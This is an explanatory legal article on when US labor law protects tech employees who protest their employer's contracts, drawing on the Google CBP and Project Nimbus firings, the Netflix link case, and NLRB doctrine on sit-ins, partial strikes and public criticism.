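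One of the workers filed a charge on December 5, 2019 (NLRB docket, *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer*). The Communications Workers of America, a union, filed another on December 16 (NLRB, *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer*). A year later, the NLRB issued a complaint against Google, but only over the firings of Berland and Spiers and the company's treatment of some other employees. The agency's General Counsel at the time was Peter Robb, an appointee of President Trump.

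According to Vice's *Here’s the NLRB Complaint Alleging Google Illegally Fired and Surveilled Workers*, prosecutors alleged two unlawful firings and also accused Google of spying on employees by viewing a slide presentation made in support of a union drive at HCL, a contractor in Pittsburgh. They said that managers had unlawfully questioned workers in November 2019 about opening calendars and documents, and had threatened reprisals to make them raise concerns through official channels.

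The allegations about rules bore most directly on Google's defense. CBS News' *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say* reported that prosecutors accused the company of enforcing its data policy "selectively and disparately", only against employees engaged in protected activity. They also alleged that in November 2019, to discourage organizing, Google began barring employees from opening each other's calendars without a business purpose.

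If that chronology was right, it weakened Google's case against Berland over the calendars, since he may have looked at some of them before the company made the rule. But Google also relied on older data policies, so the chronology would not have defeated the whole accusation. Berland testified that when Google questioned him, he said he had looked at the calendars out of concern that the company was violating employees' rights. A judge might have accepted that as a protected reason, or decided that even a good reason did not entitle him to monitor his colleagues' calendars.

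The agency dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. Bloomberg reported that their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said the Division of Advice had concluded that protest against Google's work for CBP fell outside the Act. On that view, Google would not have broken this law even if it had invented the data violations and fired the three for their petition.

In May 2021, Peter Sung Ohr, the acting General Counsel under President Biden, reversed the dismissals. He wrote that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing the three, and told the regional office to add them to the complaint unless the company settled. The office did so on June 9. The prosecutors' change of position was in line with Ohr's broader view of political advocacy, but it did not establish that the petition was protected. Dave and Love of Reuters reported that Google continued to argue that the workers had opened files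 they should not have, and that they had no right to dictate whom it did business with.

The hearing began in August 2021. By then, Berland had reached a private settlement, which the NLRB had approved in July. Neither side disclosed the terms. Michael Duff, a law professor and former NLRB attorney, told Eidelson that companies and fired workers most often use such settlements when the worker will receive back pay but won't return to the job. Berland still testified about other allegations.

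Judge Eleanor Laws ordered Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, to answer questions from the workers' lawyer. A blog post under his name had accused employees of "causing a lot of stress" by tracking colleagues' calendars. Walker said others had written the post and that he had only approved it. His testimony could have helped establish who decided to fire the workers and what those decision-makers knew about the protests.

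Another dispute was over internal documents that Google said were confidential legal material. Judge Paul Bogas ruled against the company. Google had to produce over 1,500 documents, according to Masmoudi, a Harvard law student who covered the case for the blog OnLabor. O'Brien (2022) reports in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* that some were about Project Vivian, the company's effort to discourage unionization, and its hiring of the consulting firm IRI. Google said it had decided not to use the consultants' materials or ideas.

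These documents might have helped prosecutors prove hostility to organizing, which *Wright Line* requires. They would probably have been more useful to Spiers, whose message was about labor rights, than to the employees who wrote the CBP petition. A company can oppose unions and still fire someone for an unrelated reason, and evidence of that opposition would not by itself have shown that a protest against a customer was protected.

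The hearing had been on hold for months when the remaining workers settled in March 2022. The agreement covered the four fired engineers other than Berland, and two employees who said Google had coercively questioned and unlawfully disciplined them. Its terms are confidential. The NLRB did not object, and the judge dismissed the case. The settlement also ended a lawsuit in a California court. Three of the workers had argued there that Google broke a contract by firing them after they tried to uphold the phrase "Don't be evil" in its code of conduct.

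Burgess said her clients had weighed their emotional exhaustion against their wish to reveal more about Project Vivian. Spiers told reporters, "There is no real recourse," while Google said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings and stood by its security policies.

No judge decided whether the CBP petition was for mutual aid or protection, or whether Google's data-security reasons were a pretext. Nor did anyone rule on whether employees may look for a company's plans in calendars and documents it has left open to them.

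### Sharing a link to an internal meeting

A more recent case suggests that prosecutors now give employers' confidentiality rules considerable weight. In 2022, a Netflix employee asked a question about demotions, attrition and pay at a meeting of a few hundred staff. Most of the meeting covered confidential business matters. The employee later discussed the question on Blind, a website where verified employees can talk anonymously, and linked to a recording of the meeting so that colleagues could hear the company's answer. Former employees could read the message board, but only people with a current Netflix login could open the recording. The employee removed the link when asked, and apologized. Netflix indicated that it expected to take no further action, then fired the employee the next day.

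The regional office in Oakland issued a complaint. On January 6, 2026, the Division of Advice replaced its earlier advice and told the office to dismiss the case, according to the NLRB's *Netflix, Inc., 32-CA-315576 (Case Closing Email)* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Lawfully Fired Link-Leaking Worker, NLRB Lawyers Say* (2026) reports that the agency released the new advice on March 30.

Netflix openly said it had fired the employee for sharing the link, so the Division did not have to look for a hidden motive. It found that the company's interest in confidentiality outweighed the employee's interest in sharing the link. The Division reasoned that the employee could have discussed pay without the link, and that the apology made it hard to argue that the violation was unintentional. Netflix had sometimes shared similar links with outsiders, but the Division discounted this because most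 of those examples concerned employee benefits rather than sensitive business plans.

The Division also found Netflix's confidentiality policy lawful under *Stericycle*, even though it covered "anything you learn" at the company. It reasoned that the policy's examples, such as financial data and product technology, would show employees that they could still discuss their working conditions. That is a generous reading of such a broad phrase. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* (2026) takes the advice as a sign of more lenient treatment of such policies.

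The reasoning could cause trouble for people who protest contracts, because the evidence they want to share is often the kind of business information that the Netflix policy covered. The Google engineers could argue that their case is different, since they said they had shared documents only inside the company, and the Division stressed Netflix's interest in keeping the link off outside websites. But the Division also said that the employee could have raised the issue without the link, which might apply to an internal mailing list too. An engineer who describes a contract in a petition without linking to the internal documents gives the company less to cite as a reason for firing.

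## When sit-ins, refusals to work and public attacks lose protection

Employees can lose the Act's protection because of how they protest, even if Section 7 protects their purpose and they keep confidential documents out of their petitions. They may generally stop work together, criticize their employer and talk to the press, but they may not take over the building. Several milder tactics are also risky.

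### Staying in the building

The oldest limit comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp* (1939). Strikers had seized two buildings at Fansteel's metals plant and held them for nine days. Fansteel had broken the Act before the strike, and the Board ordered it to take many of the strikers back. The Court overturned that order, holding that the Act does not take away an employer's right to dismiss people who illegally seize and hold its property. It also let Fansteel refuse to rehire employees who had helped the occupiers from outside.

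Justice Stanley Reed dissented, warning that strikes easily cause friction and that employers would use whatever misconduct followed as grounds for firing people. The law journal comment *From Nose-Thumbing to Sabotage* takes its title from this passage of his dissent.

To decide whether a short on-site work stoppage is protected, the Board uses ten factors that it listed in *Quietflex* (2005). It considers why the employees stopped work, whether they were peaceful, how long they stayed, whether they remained past the end of their shift, and whether they interfered with production or tried to seize property. It also considers whether they had a chance to raise their complaint with management, whether they had a union or a grievance procedure, whether the employer warned them to leave, and why it eventually fired them. The workers in *Quietflex*, who had gathered in the company's parking lot,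 lost protection because they refused to leave until a sheriff's deputy told them to.

The Act can protect employees who stay in their workplace after being ordered back to work. In May 2006, between 70 and 100 employees of the Hilton at Los Angeles airport gathered in the staff cafeteria to ask senior managers about a colleague's suspension. Another manager ordered them back to work three times in about half an hour, the last time threatening to suspend them. They stayed for two and a half hours, while managers kept promising to try to reach the senior managers they wanted to see. The hotel suspended 77 of them for five days. The Board found the suspensions unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Fortuna Enterprises, LP v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015).

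The hotel argued that the stoppage disrupted everyone's work because managers had to move other staff to cover for the people in the cafeteria. The Board answered that withholding labor does not interfere with production unless strikers also prevent others from working. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as reasonable, but added that the Board would not necessarily have erred by siding with the hotel. A less sympathetic Board could therefore be stricter about sit-ins without new legislation.

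Employers have a good argument for controlling their premises, because an office has to stay open to people who want no part in the protest, and a cloud company also has to protect its customers' data. Employees can usually petition, ask for a meeting or demonstrate on the sidewalk instead. The hotel argued that its "open door" policy for complaints, which employees had used successfully before, should count heavily against them. The Board gave the policy some weight, but held that employees do not have to try official channels before a peaceful stoppage.

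Andrew Strom, a union lawyer, thinks most of the ten factors are irrelevant. The Hilton dispute took nine years to resolve, partly because a long list of factors gives the losing side so many points to appeal. In *The NLRB Can Do Better When It Comes to Protecting Work Stoppages*, Strom proposes a simpler rule for people who stop work but stay in a working area. Before firing them, the employer would have to assure them that it respects their right to strike and warn them clearly of what will happen if they stay. This would help workers who fear that walking out will look like quitting, but employers could still fire anyone who ignored the warning.

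### Walking out or refusing one project

Workers who leave the building avoid the problem of occupying their employer's property. In 1962, the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected nonunion workers who had walked out of a machine shop because it was too cold. An employer cannot fire workers for a lawful strike of this kind but can sometimes replace them, according to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*. Repeated short strikes are riskier because the Board does not protect a plan to strike, return to work and strike again. Engineers who walked out every Friday until their company dropped a contract could lose protection solely because they repeated the walkouts.

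A walkout also needs a protected purpose, and a strike to make an employer drop a customer may be illegal as well as unprotected. The Act bars unions from striking to force one business to stop dealing with another. In 1982, the Supreme Court applied this ban to longshoremen who refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. A union may ask a cloud company to drop a customer, but if it calls a strike to force the company to do so, the company may be able to fire everyone who takes part. The ban applies to labor organizations and their agents, so its effect on a loose group of engineers without a union is less clear.

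Some tech workers have stayed on the job but refused to work on one project. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of engineers in Google's cloud division had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts. The company postponed it, and the engineers became heroes to some of their colleagues.

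Employees take a considerable legal risk when they keep drawing their pay but do only the parts of the job they accept. Lawyers call this a partial strike. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect it, on the reasoning that employees may stop work but may not stay on the job and set their own terms. In *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, for example, five health care employees refused to see patients. The Board found their action protected, but a federal appeals court called it a partial strike and held that the company could fire them.

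Oddly, if the air gap engineers had a protected purpose, they would have been safer walking out altogether, even though that would have harmed Google more. They could also have asked for a transfer and kept working while they waited for an answer. And if Google normally let engineers choose their projects, turning one down may not have been a strike.

Protection also depends on when and where employees protest. In July 2008, the agency's General Counsel, Ronald Meisburg, issued memo GC 08-10 on political advocacy, two years after many employees had left work to join demonstrations over immigration law. Under the memo, employees' advocacy is protected if it concerns a political issue tied to a specific employment concern, does not disrupt work, and takes place on their own time and outside work areas. If employees do the same during working time, or leave work to do it, the employer may enforce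 its ordinary rules if they are lawful and apply equally to everyone.

No later General Counsel appears to have withdrawn the memo, and it is still a sensible guide to the risks. Engineers who rally at lunch against being assigned to military work have a stronger claim to protection than engineers who miss a scheduled meeting to rally. But if their managers have always let people skip meetings for charity events, the company will find it harder to defend disciplining engineers who skip one to protest.

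### Attacking the company's work in public

Workers who protest their employer's contracts often want to persuade the public that the employer is doing something wrong. The main obstacle to legal protection for such public criticism is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcasting company involved.

Technicians at a broadcasting company's station in Charlotte, North Carolina, had been picketing peacefully in their free time over how to settle disputes about dismissals. The company left them alone and kept paying them. Then some of them distributed 5,000 handbills complaining that its new television service showed only old films and no local events, and asking whether the company considered Charlotte a "second-class" city. The handbills were signed "WBT Technicians" but did not mention their union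 or the disagreement that had led to the picketing. The company fired ten people, and the Supreme Court held that it could lawfully fire those responsible for the handbills because disloyalty to an employer is an obvious cause for dismissal.

The technicians wanted better terms from the company but hid this aim from their readers. Under the test the Board later developed from the case, employees who appeal to outsiders must make clear that their message relates to a dispute with their employer, and the message must not be "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that it loses protection.

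The NLRB's *MasTec Advanced Technologies* (2011) shows how harsh a protected message can be. MasTec installed satellite television for DirecTV and had begun docking technicians' pay if they connected too few receivers to customers' phone lines. Some technicians drove their company vans to a local television station and told a reporter that they had to lie to customers or lose money. MasTec fired 26 people. An administrative law judge thought the broadcast too damaging to deserve protection, but the Board disagreed because the technicians had made the pay dispute clear and supervisors had encouraged them to mislead customers. A false statement loses protection as malicious only if the speaker knows it is false or recklessly disregards whether it is true.

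Some courts are stricter. In 2017, the Eighth Circuit denied protection to sandwich-shop workers who put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. The workers stated on the posters that they were campaigning for paid sick leave, but the court considered their attack on the product too disloyal.

An engineer who tells a newspaper only that the company's software helps an army kill civilians is in much the same position as the Charlotte technicians, even if every word is true. The engineer would do better to add that managers assign people to this work against their will, if the dispute is about that. An internal petition carries less of this risk because the test concerns appeals to outsiders.

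### Criticism and outbursts at work

Blunt criticism inside the company is still protected if it concerns working conditions. On September 16, 2026, two Republican members of the Board and its one Democrat ruled unanimously against Snowflake, a software company, according to Duane Morris' *NLRB Affirms in Precedential Decision* (2026). At a meeting of about 25 people in 2020, a software engineer there had criticized a new procedure for approving code changes. Speaking for colleagues as well as himself, he said vague standards could lower engineers' evaluations and bonuses. Snowflake fired him about two months later, and a human resources memo cited his comments.

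The Board found that the procedure directly affected working conditions and carried implied penalties, although Snowflake called it a purely business decision. The Board ordered the company to offer the employee his job back. The decision helps engineers who object to how a contract makes them work, but it does much less for those who demand that their employer drop a customer.

The Snowflake engineer used no threats or profanity. A week later, the Board made it easier for employers to punish employees who use either. Under its earlier tests, employees had some leeway to lose their temper during protected activity. If someone swore at a manager, the Board considered where it happened, what they were discussing, how bad the outburst was and whether the employer had provoked it by breaking the law. Separate tests covered picket lines and social media posts.

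In the third *Lion Elastomers* decision, on September 23, the Board replaced all of these with *Wright Line*, the test it already used to find an employer's real reason for a firing. Suppose an engineer swears at a vice president while objecting to a forced transfer to a military project. As Nutter explains, the company can now win by proving that it would have punished the same language outside protected activity, for instance in an argument about the cafeteria.

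Littler noted that the ruling rests mostly on procedural grounds. An appeals court had thrown out the 2023 decision, so the Board concluded that its stricter 2020 precedent still applied. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* suggested that this leaves the Board's view of outbursts somewhat uncertain. The ruling concerns abusive conduct, so it does not obviously change the rules on sit-ins or attacks on a product.

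Even before this change, some scholars thought the law had become too hard on protesters. LeClercq (2025), in *Labor Strife and Peace*, argues that the Board and the courts have eroded protection for workers without a union. In this account, the Act's drafters expected some conflict at work because conflict builds the solidarity workers need to organize and bargain. Judges and Board members came to treat peace as a condition of protection, when it was supposed to be the eventual result. LeClercq concludes that employers can now fire people for incivility or hostility "with near impunity".

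That is too strong a description of the law, given the rulings for the hotel workers and the Snowflake engineer. It is closer to what happens in practice, since the engineer waited six years for his ruling. The argument also fits many tech workers, who have no union to negotiate for them and often find out who agrees with them only by protesting.

### The Google sit-ins over Project Nimbus

On April 16, 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at two Google offices to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. They sat in a common area in New York and occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, in Sunnyvale, California. The sit-ins lasted eight to ten hours, depending on the account, and ended when police arrested nine people who had refused to leave.

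Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all within a week or so. Its head of security, Chris Rackow, told staff that the protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues. The protesters denied being disruptive. Some of the fired employees said they had only stood nearby or stopped to talk, but Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was personally involved in disruptive activity inside its buildings.

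On April 29, 2024, workers filed a charge alleging that Google had retaliated against about 50 people for taking part, or seeming to take part, in a "peaceful, non-disruptive protest" directly connected to their working conditions. In May 2026, the NLRB's docket for the case, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed it as open and showed no documents after the charge.

The Google workers first have to show that their sit-ins had a protected purpose. The charge over the Microsoft vigil failed on this point. The Google workers could cite the organizers' demand that the company also stop what they called the harassment and censorship of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees. Prosecutors would have to decide whether that was a real aim of the sit-ins. If it was, the outcome could differ from worker to worker.

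The people who stayed until the police came have the weakest case. They remained at least three times as long as the hotel workers and ignored orders to leave, and nobody suggests that managers had encouraged them to wait. The Sunnyvale protesters had also taken over an executive's office, which is hard to distinguish from seizing property. The New York protesters can argue that a common area is more like a cafeteria and that colleagues could work around them. The two sides disagree about whether anyone prevented others from working, which is a question of evidence.

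Supporters who joined temporarily and left when told to have a stronger claim to protection. If they came on a break and blocked nobody, they did little more than attend a demonstration at work. But *Fansteel* also denied protection to employees who helped the occupiers, so someone who brought food to people refusing to leave, or kept a door open for them, could lose it too.

Bystanders may have the easiest case. In 1964, the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the Act by firing someone for misconduct during protected activity if the misconduct never happened, even if the employer honestly believed it had. In *Jefferson Standard*, the Board ordered the company to reinstate one of the ten technicians because he had neither sponsored nor distributed the handbills. Google would therefore need evidence of what each person did, such as video or door records, not just what the group did.

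But that protection depends on the purpose of the protest. If the sit-ins were only about the contract, they were not protected, and the Act does not forbid an employer to fire someone it wrongly believes joined an unprotected protest. An employee who only walked past could therefore lose their case for the same reason as the people in Kurian's office.
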